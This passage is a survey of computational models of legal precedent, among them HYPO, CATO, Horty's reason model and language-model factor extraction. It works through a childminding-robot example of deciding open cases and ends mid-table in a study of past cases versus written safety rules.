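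HYPO compares cases along thirteen dimensions, which are legally relevant features such as the number of outsiders to whom a company disclosed its secret. It cites a precedent for one side, answers for the other side by distinguishing that precedent or citing a counterexample, and then replies for the first side. The user decides which argument is better.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It has 148 cases and replaces the dimensions with 26 factors. It also has a hierarchy that shows which broader conclusions each factor supports, and students can use the hierarchy to play down a difference between two cases. For example, suppose the defendant in a precedent had signed a confidentiality agreement and the present defendant has not. The plaintiff can reply that the present defendant knew the information was confidential, which also helps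 to show a confidential relationship.

The move from dimensions to factors is a clear example of what the objection describes. HYPO worked from the facts of a case, but in CATO only the analyst who prepares the case sees those facts. As Bench-Capon points out, the analyst also decides where a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other, so the two sides no longer argue about where that point lies.

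However, the analysts based their choice of factors on what judges had written, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) describe in *Precedential Constraint*. CATO has one factor for taking security measures and another, favouring the defendant, for taking none, because judges had said that a company's failure to protect its secret strengthened the defendant's case. It has no factor for keeping the secret from outsiders, because the analysts found no judge who had counted this in the company's favour.

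The list also grew as the analysts read more cases. Fourteen of CATO's factors correspond to dimensions in HYPO, and the other twelve are new. People can inspect and correct a published list like this, which answers part of the objection. A robot limited to a list fixed before the evening begins cannot decide partway through that pyjamas matter, but it also cannot add the eclipse, so someone else must be able to extend the list.

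Adding to the list of factors can undo forced outcomes, which new cases alone cannot do. If the parents keep "dinner unfinished" and add "felt unwell" as a factor against staying up, Emma is no longer guaranteed to be allowed to stay up when she is ill. The parents would also have to check the old cases for the new factor. If Emma had felt unwell on Jo's night and nobody recorded it, the robot could later refuse to let her stay up when she is ill, because the record would wrongly show a difference between the two evenings.

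### Precedents about whether a factor is present

Even with an agreed list of factors, someone has to judge whether each one is present, a step called factor ascription. If Max has written his essay but has not copied it out neatly, is his homework unfinished? Lawyers and philosophers call words like "unfinished" open-textured, meaning that they clearly apply in some cases and doubtfully in others, and no definition settles all the doubtful cases in advance. Trade-secret law has many such words. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the "extent" of a company's precautions and the "ease or difficulty" of copying its information among the factors courts should consider.

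Precedent can help here too. If Jack rules that an essay counts as finished before Max has copied it out, the robot can follow that ruling next time. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call such decisions ascription precedents and distinguish them from preference precedents, which rank factors against each other. In their account, a court therefore reasons from precedent in two stages, first using the facts to decide which factors are present and then using the factors to decide the case.

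They also think that courts should compare cases one issue at a time. A plaintiff in a trade-secret case has to prove several things, including that the information was valuable and that the defendant either obtained it improperly or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. Other precedents, which they call framework precedents, set out which issues a court must consider.

Dividing cases this way lets precedents force more outcomes. In the K & G case, the court held that the uniqueness of the plaintiff's product outweighed the possibility of reverse-engineering it (working out its secret by examining it). In the National Instrument Labs case, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed the plaintiff's disclosure of it during negotiations. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* had all four factors. If we compare whole cases, neither precedent forces the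 outcome, because each lacked one of the two factors favouring the defendant. If we compare them issue by issue, K & G settles in the plaintiff's favour whether the information was valuable, and National Instrument Labs does the same for whether there was a confidential relationship. Nobody contested the remaining issues, so the plaintiff has to win.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson cite a test of a program that predicted outcomes by issue. It made a prediction, right or wrong, in 99.5% of cases, while a program that compared whole cases did so in 73.1%.

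### Whether behaving at home outweighs misbehaving at school

If a precedent can settle an issue, perhaps it can also settle smaller questions on the way to it. Canavotto and Horty propose a model that allows this in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. The lowest level of the model contains base-level factors, and people agree on how to apply these. The next level contains intermediate factors, whose application people may dispute, and the issues that determine the outcome are above those. Van Woerkom and colleagues extend the a fortiori model in a similar way, so that precedents can force intermediate conclusions too.

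In Canavotto and Horty's example, Jo decides whether Emma can have ice cream. Emma has folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor. At school she handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. Jo reasons in steps. Emma folded her clothes, so she tidied her room, and so she behaved at home. She was inattentive in class, so she misbehaved at school. Jo decides that behaving at home matters more, so Emma can have ice cream.

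Max then asks Jack. He has made his bed, but he interrupted his teacher.

| | Emma | Max |
|---|---|---|
| At home | folded clothes; threw toys on the floor | made his bed |
| At school | handed in homework; inattentive in class | interrupted the teacher |
| Intermediate factors | behaved at home; misbehaved at school | behaved at home; misbehaved at school |

In the hierarchical model, Jack has to say yes because Jo has already ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school. The original reason model, which Canavotto and Horty call flat, has no middle steps. In that model, Jo has ranked folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive but hasn't compared making a bed with interrupting a teacher, so Jack is free to refuse.

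Bench-Capon thinks the flat answer is correct. In his view, issues are part of the law because statutes and leading cases state them, but researchers invented the intermediate factors to describe how judges reason. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of trade-secret law. But they are interested in reasoning with norms more generally, and families, for example, often broadly agree that making your bed is part of tidying your room.

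Another of Bench-Capon's arguments applies to families. Interrupting a teacher disturbs the whole class, while an inattentive child mostly harms herself. Jack can agree that both are misbehaviour and still think that only the inattentive child should get ice cream. The hierarchical model rules this out because it gives "misbehaved at school" the same weight whatever the child did. If Jo meant that any good behaviour at home outweighs any misbehaviour at school, her decision binds Jack. If she only meant to excuse an inattentive child, the model makes her decision broader than she intended. A robot would need to know which she meant before it used the intermediate ranking.

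The models can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive. Jo decides that Emma behaved at school because she handed in her homework, and allows ice cream because Emma behaved at home. Max also folded his clothes and was inattentive, but he didn't hand in his homework. Under the hierarchical model, Jack is free to decide either way, since Max misbehaved at school. But if we reduce Jo's reason to folded clothes, Jack must say yes under the flat model.

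That looks wrong, and both sides try to avoid it. Bench-Capon would include the homework in Jo's reason, so that the reason no longer covers Max. Canavotto and Horty reply that nobody gets ice cream just for handing in homework. They call the homework an enabler, a condition that lets another fact count as a reason without being a reason itself. The standard reason model has no way to represent enablers. Adding the homework to the reason gives the right result for Max but a less accurate account of why Emma got ice cream.

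### Whether the regress ends

Using precedents to ascribe factors seems to lead to a regress. If Jack's ruling about the essay binds the robot, the robot has to decide whether the next piece of homework is relevantly similar to that essay. This requires another description, which someone may also dispute. A further precedent can settle that dispute, but then the robot has to describe the situation in the terms that precedent used.

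The regress stops at the base-level factors only because Canavotto and Horty define them as factors whose application nobody disputes. They point out that rankings of base-level factors would also be irrelevant if courts did not broadly agree on what those factors were. The stopping point therefore depends on people agreeing, and it can move. "Threw toys on the floor" is a good base-level factor until a child leaves a toy on a rug and someone argues about whether the rug is part of the floor. The parents then have to settle that question, but they don't need to define "floor" for every possible case.

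The objection is right that a semantics of precedent does not produce its own descriptions, but the semantics is useful once it has them, as the drop from 16,384 possibilities to six shows. Describing a situation still takes judgment, but that judgment is often easier than the original one. For example, Jack and Jo may disagree about whether homework matters more than age but agree that Max has not done his homework.

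### Ages, hours and other degrees

The factor "nine or over" is based on a number, the child's age. Suppose the robot records each child's exact age instead. Jo lets nine-year-old Emma stay up and says that eight is old enough. An eight-year-old friend then asks to stay up on an otherwise identical evening. Since Jo's reason covers the friend, we would expect the reason model to force permission.

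In Horty's first version for dimensions, Jo's threshold made no difference. Reasons could state thresholds, such as "at least eight", but the robot could still refuse the friend because she was "at most eight". That reason didn't apply on Jo's night because Emma was nine, so the two decisions did not contradict each other.

*From Cases to Decisions through ASP* (Chroust, 2025) sets out Horty's proof that, when situations are described by dimensions, the reason model forces only what the a fortiori model forces. The stated reasons become irrelevant because, if a new situation is even slightly weaker than a precedent on some dimension, a court can cite its exact value on that dimension as a reason for the opposite outcome. A value on a scale, such as an age, can be a reason for either outcome, but a yes-or-no factor favours only one side, so yes-or-no factors avoid this problem. For example,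 a child who hasn't done her chores lacks one reason for staying up, but this doesn't give the robot a reason to refuse her.

Horty's 2021 repair adds another comparison. When Jo decides that being at least eight is enough, she also ranks this reason above the opposite reason, being at most eight. The robot can then no longer use the friend's age as a reason to refuse her.

The repair leaves a gap, which Chroust illustrates with an example from a thesis by Thölke. An animal shelter lets someone adopt a dog because she earns at least $1,000 a month. She actually earns $1,200 and has never had a pet. The next applicant earns $1,100 and has kept a fish, which counts in his favour. He meets the stated threshold and has more experience with pets. Yet under the repaired model the shelter may reject him for earning at most $1,150 and never having had a pet that counts for more than a cat. The model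 permits this because the first decision's reason did not mention pets.

If the shelter had added to its reason that even someone with no pets could adopt, it would have had to accept the second applicant under the model. The extra condition makes the precedent bind in more cases, although it should normally make the reason cover fewer. Chroust proves that adding a condition to a reason can even make a consistent case base inconsistent, which cannot happen with yes-or-no factors.

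Henry Prakken, who works on AI and law, closes the gap by requiring every reason to state a threshold for every dimension, which is a lot to ask of a parent giving a reason at bedtime. In Chroust's own model, the program fills in whatever the reason leaves out. For each dimension the reason mentions, it replaces the precedent's actual value with the stated threshold. It keeps the actual values on the other dimensions and then applies the a fortiori test. The shelter's first decision becomes a decision to accept someone with $1,000 a month and no pets. The second applicant is stronger on both counts, so the shelter has to accept him.

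Keeping the actual values on the other dimensions can make a precedent too narrow. Suppose Emma had read thirty pages on the night Jo let her stay up because of her age. Jo's decision would then not cover a child of the same age who had read only twenty-nine, even though Jo never mentioned reading.

Chroust's model also binds people to thresholds they may have stated carelessly. Someone might say that the basketball player Kobe Bryant, at 1.98 metres, is tall because anyone over 1.80 metres is tall. If he then meets Isiah Thomas, who is 1.85 metres, and no longer wants to call that height tall, the model still requires him to. Chroust accepts this result because the speaker has changed his mind about the threshold, which is closer to overruling than to distinguishing.

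Chroust implemented his model and Horty's repaired model in answer set programming, a language in which the programmer states conditions and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them. He tested them on twenty randomly generated bedtime decisions with five dimensions, including screen time and pages read. Ten decisions favored each side, giving a hundred opposing pairs, of which 20 were inconsistent under Horty's model and 35 under Chroust's. Chroust then took eight decisions that were consistent with each other and tested whether they forced an outcome on the facts of the remaining twelve. They did so in two situations under Horty's model and eight under Chroust's. The programs' results matched his hand calculations.

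Five of the eight forced outcomes came from one case, in which a child who had screamed and spent four hours in front of a screen could still stay up because she had read at least ten pages. No real parent made that decision. The test shows that Chroust's model can force many more outcomes, but that one generous reason can account for most of them.

Adam Rigoni instead gives each dimension a switching point, where it stops favouring one side and begins to favour the other. If the switching point for age is eight, the friend's age counts in favour of staying up and the robot cannot cite it against her. Bench-Capon and Atkinson think precedents about degrees belong in the first stage, where courts decide which factors are present. In one of their examples, a court has to decide whether someone has been abroad long enough to change where he pays tax. If an earlier court treated eighteen months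 as a long absence, any longer absence also counts as long. If the judge said that anything over a year was long, an absence of thirteen months counts too. There may also be a middle range that favours neither side.

Some dimensions cannot be divided up separately. For example, ten pages is a lot of reading for a five-year-old but very little for a twenty-year-old. Chroust leaves this problem open. Bench-Capon and Atkinson mention a possible solution for the tax example, a single factor for earning enough abroad given the length of the absence. The parents could similarly use "read a lot for her age". The program can then compare cases as before, but someone has to decide how much reading is a lot at each age.

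### Language models that read the facts

A childminding robot would probably use a language model to turn what it sees and hears into factors. Zhang and Ashley studied whether such models represent CATO's 26 factors internally in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026). They had one language model write thousands of passages of two to four sentences, each expressing a chosen factor. A second model labelled the passages using the factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. In one passage, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, so the factor for taking no security measures is present. When people checked 220 passages without seeing the labels, they agreed with the models on 217, or 98.6%.

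The accuracy is high, but the task was easy because Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the models had confirmed its intended factor, and they allowed other factors only if these followed from the intended one. Court opinions are much longer and often contain several factors at once. They also include claims that the court rejects, so a model has to distinguish a judge's finding that a product was easy to copy from a record of the defendant's argument that it was.

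For the main experiment, Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the internal states of three small models. The classifiers separated passages with a factor from passages without it almost perfectly. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did almost as well, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal test rather than just the vocabulary.

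One factor is present if someone could have reverse-engineered the information, and another if the defendant actually did. In the smallest model, the same internal feature is the best single detector of both. It probably responds to any talk of reverse engineering, which would not be enough to tell the two factors apart.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested the second stage instead. It gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of cases already described as factors, together with CATO's hierarchy. The models did well at listing the differences that could distinguish a precedent. They were right 65% to 92% of the time about whether a lawyer could emphasise or play down a given difference. When asked to find every difference that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side could not play down, they gave exactly the right set 11% to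 34% of the time. They also used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

Newer models may do much better, but the robot does not need a language model to compare cases. Zhang and colleagues marked the models' answers with an ordinary program that applies the definitions exactly. A sensible design would use a language model to identify the factors and a program like theirs for the comparison.

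Small errors in the first stage still add up. If a model is right about each of 26 factors 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will describe only about 77% of cases without a mistake. Not every mistake changes the outcome, though. Under Jo's and Jack's original decisions, for example, only age and homework matter.

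## What an agent should do when no precedent decides the case

Suppose Emma's first night repeats exactly, except that she has a fever. The robot has only the two original decisions in its memory, and the parents have added fever to its list as a factor against staying up. Precedent no longer requires the robot to let Emma stay up, because she now has a factor against her that she lacked when Jo said yes. If Max's night repeats with a fever, the robot must still refuse him, because Jack's reason for refusing still applies and the fever adds nothing in Max's favour.

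A new factor frees the decision-maker only if it helps the side that lost in the precedent. Each of the sixteen evenings can now happen with or without a fever:

| | Permission forced | Refusal forced | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Fever | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A fever removes every guarantee of permission but leaves all the refusals in place. An eclipse removes all the refusals but leaves the guarantees of permission. If both happen on the same night, precedent doesn't decide any of the sixteen evenings, and even a thousand more decisions wouldn't change that if none of them involved a fever or an eclipse.

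Other kinds of novelty matter less. Precedent forced permission in Emma's Saturday case even though neither parent had seen that combination of factors. Every factor in the cousin's Monday case was familiar, yet precedent left the decision open.

The definition should leave tonight's case open, because Jo compared Emma's age with an unfinished dinner, not with a fever. If the definition required permission tonight, it would attribute to Jo a judgment she never made, and Emma might suffer for it. Horty wants an account of precedent that leaves later decision-makers free to deal with new situations, and the reason model does this by leaving such cases open.

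But the robot still has to do something at bedtime, and being free to choose doesn't settle what it should do. If both were on the list, a grazed knee would free it just as much as a temperature of 40 degrees. Precedent still limits its reasons a little. It may refuse Emma because of the fever, or because of the fever and the dinner together, but not because of the dinner alone, since Jo ranked age above the dinner.

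### Letting the robot weigh the reasons

Horty's own proposal is constrained natural reasoning. In natural reasoning, a person lists the reasons on each side, gives each the importance she thinks it deserves, and acts on the stronger side. The constrained version is the same, except that where a ranking of two reasons follows from the precedents, she uses that ranking instead of her own.

Suppose the robot thinks an unfinished dinner matters more than age, and a fever matters more than either. It has to give up its view about dinner, because Jo decided otherwise. It may keep its view about the fever, so it sends Emma to bed and gives the fever as its reason. Horty works out the details in default logic, which deals with rules that hold unless something defeats them. He shows that an agent who treats the precedents' rankings as absolute and otherwise reasons naturally will always make decisions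 the reason model permits.

This method gives the robot an answer every night without contradicting the parents, and it is roughly what Jack did when he first had to consider homework. But Jack is Max's father, so his opinions about bedtime are supposed to count, whereas the robot's opinions come from whoever built or trained it. The parents gave the robot precedents partly to avoid depending on those opinions, and with this method they would still depend on them on half of the feverish evenings.

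The robot can also easily satisfy the constraint without respecting its purpose. Suppose it gives great weight to dinner and almost none to a slight fever. The constraint allows it to refuse Emma because of "dinner unfinished and fever", since nobody has ranked that pair below her age. The fever makes the refusal permissible, but the robot's decision rests mainly on the view about dinner that Jo rejected.

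### Looking for a principle

Dworkin thought that a judge should look for the principles behind past decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this view, a later court must follow the set of principles that best fits and justifies all the past results together. Finding these principles is like reaching reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they agree, except that a judge can rarely adjust the decided cases.

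Several principles may fit the same precedents. Caputo cites Dworkin's discussion of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which a mother suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene of an accident or reached it soon afterwards. Those decisions fit the principle that only people at or near the scene can recover damages, but they also fit the principle that careless drivers must pay for any emotional harm they could have foreseen. Dworkin's judge has to decide which principle better justifies the earlier decisions, and that is partly a moral question.

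The household has the same problem. "Children earn more freedom as they grow up, provided they do their schoolwork" fits both of the parents' decisions. So does "bedtime should leave a child fit for the next day", if Jo thought a nine-year-old could cope with a late night and Jack thought Max would have to get up early to finish his homework. Under either principle, the young cousin probably goes to bed on Monday. But the principles differ on Emma's fever, which has nothing to do with growing up or schoolwork and may well affect how she feels tomorrow.

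Unlike a list of factors, a principle can apply to something nobody listed, which is its great advantage. A robot given the principle that bedtime is set for the sake of the next day could work out why a fever matters before anyone told it.

Alexander and another law professor, Kenneth Kress, object that some past decisions are mistakes, so a principle that fits all of them must be mistaken too. They ask why the new case should not be decided on its merits instead. According to the encyclopedia, the usual reply is that an imperfect principle can still carry some weight if it explains the cases and is close to the correct one. That seems reasonable for a court with hundreds of past decisions, but with only two, the robot would choose the principle mostly by its own moral judgment, so the method would differ little from constrained natural reasoning.

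Even the right principle needs interpretation. Caputo describes an experiment in which Kundu and colleagues gave a model one general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback alone. But more specific principles allowed finer control, and the model had to work out what "good for humanity" meant from its training data, where some perspectives appear more often than others. A robot with the principle "leave the child fit for the next day" would have to work out what "fit" means in the same way.

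### Reasoning by analogy

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people are often surer about particular cases than about any theory that would explain them. They can therefore agree on a result while disagreeing about why it is right, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Suppose Jack and Jo once kept Emma home from a swimming lesson because she had a cold. Jo was worried about Emma, and Jack was worried that the other children would catch it, but they could agree to keep her home without settling which worry mattered more.

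The robot could treat the swimming lesson as an analogy. Emma missed a treat because she was ill, so perhaps she should miss this one too. But analogies don't bind the way precedents do. Lamond explains in the encyclopedia that a court need not extend a decision whose reasoning it finds unpersuasive.

Analogies also vary in strength. If people may lawfully consent to being tattooed, that is a strong argument for letting them consent to decorative branding. Consent to boxing is a weaker argument for letting them consent to sadomasochistic injuries. Similarity also depends on the question. A knife is like a gun if we are talking about weapons, and like a teaspoon if we are talking about cutlery.

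Whether the swimming lesson is like a late night in front of the television depends on why Emma stayed at home. Jo's worry applies to both, but Jack's applies only to swimming, because nobody else will catch anything if Emma watches television in her own living room. The parents could agree about swimming without agreeing on a reason, but the robot now needs to know the reason. Analogy works best where decision-makers share most of their values, as Lamond says of judges. Jo and Jack have different worries, so the robot might do better to ask one of them.

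### Asking a parent

Under a semantics of precedent, the robot should ask exactly when the situation is free. If Jo answers "no, because she has a fever", her decision forces a refusal on all eight free evenings on which the child has a fever. If she only says "no", the robot can safely assume only that all the factors against Emma together were enough for a refusal, which settles just the four evenings on which the child has also left her dinner. The robot should therefore ask for Jo's reason as well as her answer.

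*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes Pepper, a humanoid robot that asks questions of this kind. Pepper starts with a set of actions it can perform, such as talking, but doesn't know where they are acceptable. In each new setting, such as a bathroom, it asks a person which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden. It stores each answer as a norm for that setting, with an interval that represents its uncertainty, and adjusts the interval when it gets another answer about the same setting.

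Unlike the reason model, Pepper's method stores no ranking of reasons that could apply in a different setting. It would put two people's conflicting answers into the same interval, without showing which considerations they ranked differently. The experiments also covered only the learning of norms, and the researchers left for future work having the robot consult those norms before acting.

Parents could answer some questions before they come up. Caputo describes a University of Washington team that asks experts which features of a case would change their view of it. A language model then varies those features to produce new cases for members of the public to judge. Jack and Jo could do something similar, and would probably think of a fever, but they might miss something as unusual as an eclipse.

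If the agent asks the parents, they may not answer in time. It may also ask them too often, since many free situations are trivial. Parents who get five calls during a film will not think carefully about the fifth.

### A default while the robot waits

Law has rules for ending a dispute when the arguments run out. Lamond calls them closure rules and gives the example of deciding in favour of a criminal defendant. The household could have a rule that a child goes to bed unless a precedent supports staying up or a parent allows it. The robot could apply this rule immediately, and the children would know what to expect. If the rule wrongly sends Emma to bed, she can usually watch television another night.

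However, refusing is cautious only when the child can safely do without what she wants. If Emma has a fever and asks for water, or asks the robot to ring her mother, refusing is the dangerous choice. Someone therefore has to set a suitable default for each kind of request, which means foreseeing what kinds there will be. Precedent was attractive because this is difficult to do.

For bedtimes, at least, the robot can combine these methods. It can send Emma to bed tonight, ask Jo about it once Jo is free, and store Jo's answer as the precedent. Principles and analogies can help it explain the problem to Jo and suggest an answer. Poor judgment by the robot then matters much less, because Jo makes the lasting decision.

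### What exists of the robot childminder

*Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke, 2024) summarises a 2022 paper in which Canavotto and Horty proposed using precedent outside the law. They discuss a childcare robot and the choice between possible recipients of a donated organ. In the system they envisage, one program collects cases, either by observing people or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents, and encodes them in a logical form. A separate program then applies the reason model to work out what those cases require in a new situation.

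Machine learning would make it practical to collect many cases, and people could still inspect each case and follow the reasoning from it. Thölke thinks automating the collection is realistic because each case has a simple form. That may be optimistic, since the program would have to identify both what the parents did and their reasons, which parents often don't state.

Most of the system is still a proposal. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023), a talk with the same title as the paper, presented the childminder as one possible application, alongside open questions and work in progress. The mathematics of the reason model is well developed, and programs such as Chroust's can apply versions of it to cases already in the right form. The robot that watches a family and assembles its own case base has not yet been built.

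A manufacturer could supply each robot with decisions from many families so that it doesn't start with an empty memory. Thölke points out that those families are very unlikely to agree on everything. The methods for inconsistent case bases would let the robot keep working despite the disagreements, but Emma's bedtime might then depend on what other families had decided for their own children.

*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) sketches a different childminder, a robot called Rosie that relies on a language model. A child under three asks Rosie for large scissors so that he can cut up paper and colour the pieces. Rosie consults the model and learns that fetching the scissors would violate two norms. It then asks the model for another action that would satisfy the child's request without violating them. The scenario is only an illustration, but in it Rosie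 looks for an option that nobody has put forward, which a court normally cannot do.

### When precedent rules out every action

The reason model was designed for disputes with two sides, in which some decision is always permitted even if the precedents conflict. In *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Canavotto restates this result in terms of obligations. A robot usually has more than two possible actions. If its designers turn each action into a separate yes-or-no question, the result holds for each question, but the answers together may leave the robot with no permitted action.

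Suppose Emma wakes up crying with earache while the parents are out. The robot can give her a painkiller, ring the parents or leave her until morning. On three earlier nights, when she was also crying with earache, the parents gave a babysitter these rulings:

| Action | Ruling | Reason | What the babysitter could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a painkiller | no (Jo) | Emma had already had a dose | ring the parents |
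| Ring the parents | no (Jack) | it was after midnight | give a painkiller |
| Leave her until morning | no (Jo) | Emma was in pain | ring the parents or give a painkiller |

Tonight Emma has already had a dose, it is after midnight and she is in pain. None of the three actions has anything in its favour that it didn't have on the earlier night, so precedent requires a "no" to each. The parents haven't contradicted themselves, because they ruled on a different question each time. But the robot cannot obey all three rulings, because doing nothing means leaving Emma until morning and asking for help means ringing the parents.

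Comparing the actions in pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the parents had ruled that ringing is better than giving a second dose, that waiting is better than ringing after midnight, and that giving a painkiller is better than leaving Emma in pain. Each comparison is reasonable by itself. All three apply tonight, so every action the robot could take is worse than another.

The designers could instead add a factor in favour of each action, "precedent rules out the alternatives". None of the earlier nights had this factor, so precedent no longer settles any of the three questions. This describes the situation more accurately, because neither parent has ever decided what to do when every option is bad, but the robot still has to choose.

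Thölke argues that a general model needs more than two outcomes, because an agent cannot choose the lesser evil if every bad option has the same label. Suppose the parents had recorded that a second dose is dangerous and a call after midnight is merely annoying. The robot could then work out that it should call them. Like Rosie, it could also look for a fourth action, such as sending a text message. A simpler safeguard is for the parents to say in advance that no precedent forbids the robot to call for help.

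### Whether the robot's own choices count

A court's decision on an open question of law can bind later courts because the legal system has a rule that makes it binding. A robot has no such rule unless someone gives it one. Suppose the robot's choices count in the same way as the parents' decisions, and it lets Emma stay up with a fever because she is nine. That choice now requires permission on four of the feverish evenings that were previously undecided. If Emma has a fever again the next night and her homework is done, Jack must let her stay up, although neither parent has ever said that age matters more than a fever. The robot is likely to decide many more small questions than the parents do, so most of the household's priorities could soon come from the robot.

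The English courts avoid the corresponding problem through their hierarchy, since the House of Lords did not have to follow the Court of Appeal. Similarly, the robot's choices could bind the robot but not the parents.

The parents could also say that the robot's choices never count as precedents. It might then send Emma to bed with a fever one night and let Lena stay up with one the next, even if the two evenings were otherwise identical. Lamond's discussion of equality helps explain what would be wrong with this. Equality is no reason to repeat a mistake, but if the arguments permitted either answer, the earlier decision was not a mistake, and it is fairer to give the next person the same answer. On some free evenings either answer is acceptable, but on others there is a right answer that the case base doesn't contain. If the robot lets a child with a high fever stay up, it shouldn't do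 so again for the sake of consistency.

The children's expectations matter less, because the parents can control them. Lamond gives the example of a company that orders stationery from a supplier at the start of the year. The supplier may hope for another order but isn't entitled to expect one. Some institutions that normally follow their past decisions announce that a particular decision sets no precedent. Jack and Jo could similarly tell the children that whatever the robot decides for itself applies to that night only.

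A compromise is to store the robot's choices separately from the parents' decisions. The robot's choices would bind it until a parent confirmed or changed them, so it would treat Emma and Lena alike. The robot should not record anything it did by default while waiting for an answer. Otherwise, if it sent Emma to bed because Jo didn't pick up the phone, and recorded "fever" as the reason, a missed call would settle all eight free evenings. Separate storage controls only what the formal program treats as binding, though. If a language model can see its own earlier choices, they may affect its later ones whether or not they count as precedents.

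## Language models that are given past cases

A robot built around a language model can read past decisions as ordinary text, alongside a description of the evening it has to decide about. No program lists the factors or compares the reasons. The past cases make some answers more likely than others, but no answer is forced, excluded or free.

This saves a lot of work because nobody has to list the relevant factors in advance, and the model may take a fever or an eclipse into account without being told that it matters. But the model gives a likely answer, even when precedent requires a particular one. If Jo's decision entitles Emma to stay up and the model lets her do so nine times out of ten, it breaks the precedent the other time. The parents would also want to know how the model uses a past case, because it might copy the outcome without checking whether the reason for it still applies.

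### Collecting cases for a model to follow

The University of Washington project that varies cases to find out what changes people's minds began as a plan for a store of precedents. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started with 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells the data of its millions of users asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

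In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice that cites particular laws. For the game company, the experts said the appropriate reply depended on details such as whether any users were children and whether the advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then rewrote the question to vary one of these details at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it for themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate each kind of reply for appropriateness and possible harm.

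A precedent in this repository is a question together with people's ratings of the possible replies, and it has no case rule. The experts' features resemble factors, but nobody has to record which reply each one favours, so a program could not use them to work out which reply the precedents force. Feng and colleagues meant the repository to supplement written principles. They described how to build it but did not test whether a model with access to it gives better replies.

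Caputo explains why giving a model past cases might make its behaviour easier to predict. Suppose one model is told to be just and fair, and another is given a range of decisions that people consider just and fair. The first has to rely on what those words meant in its training data, while the second can look for a pattern in the decisions. The people who chose the decisions know what they contain, which should help them predict what the second model will do.

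Caputo doubts that cases alone can achieve this, because they don't specify which similarities matter. People could add examples until only one pattern fitted, but they might then have to cover almost every situation in advance. Caputo therefore suggests combining the two methods. People would choose principles, a model would generate borderline applications, and people would judge whether each was correct. Jack and Jo could adopt the principle that bedtime should leave a child fit for the next day, and say whether it rules out a late film on a Friday or a late night with a slight cold. Their answers would give "fit" a more definite meaning than the model's training data does. Nobody has yet tested this combination.

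### Past decisions compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested past decisions against written rules. A program first finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new case. The decision-maker marks each as applying or not, which Chen and Zhang compare to adopting or distinguishing a precedent. The program then works out the decision from the cases marked as applying, with a rule for breaking ties.

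They tried this with 95 people and with GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments posted in three Reddit communities, and the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups of users. Both groups had often seen toxic posts, but only one was made up of people who had been targets themselves. For comparison, other participants used written guidelines instead of cases, as did GPT-4 Turbo in a second set of runs.

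The table gives the gain in accuracy from using cases instead of guidelines, in percentage points.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Users not targeted by toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Users targeted by toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain because the human participants judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games. Communities have many unwritten norms, and a newcomer can learn some of them from past decisions. Chen and Zhang suggest that cases helped less in r/AmItheAsshole, where people discuss who was at fault in a quarrel, because its moderators tolerate more doubtful comments.

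After marking the cases, the human participants also gave their own decisions, which did not have to match the marked cases. In the four groups where the full method helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with written guidelines. Seeing the past cases was therefore not enough, and people did better when the cases they had accepted as similar determined the answer, even if they would have decided differently. The exception was again r/AmItheAsshole, where the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with guidelines. Chen and Zhang could not make this comparison for GPT-4 Turbo because the cases would not all fit into one prompt.

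Past cases constrain decisions less here than in the reason model. Participants had to mark whether a case applied but not explain why, so someone who disliked a past decision could avoid following it by marking the case as different. The reason model would allow this only if the factors differed in a relevant way. Chen and Zhang also measured how well the method reproduced what moderators and users had decided. This tests prediction, so a method would score well even if it learned to copy decisions made for bad reasons, such as Jack's refusals on Thursdays when he is tired.

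Past cases added much less to a system that already applied written rules step by step. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, built a program that checks photographs and advertisements against safety rules. It breaks each rule into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an obstruction and whether it is inside a corridor, and combines the answers using logic. In an additional test, they gave the program three similar past cases for each new image.

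They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a system misses violations and when it reports false ones. With the model Gemma 4 26B, the past cases raised the score as follows:

| Rules | Without past cases | With past cases |
|---|---|---|
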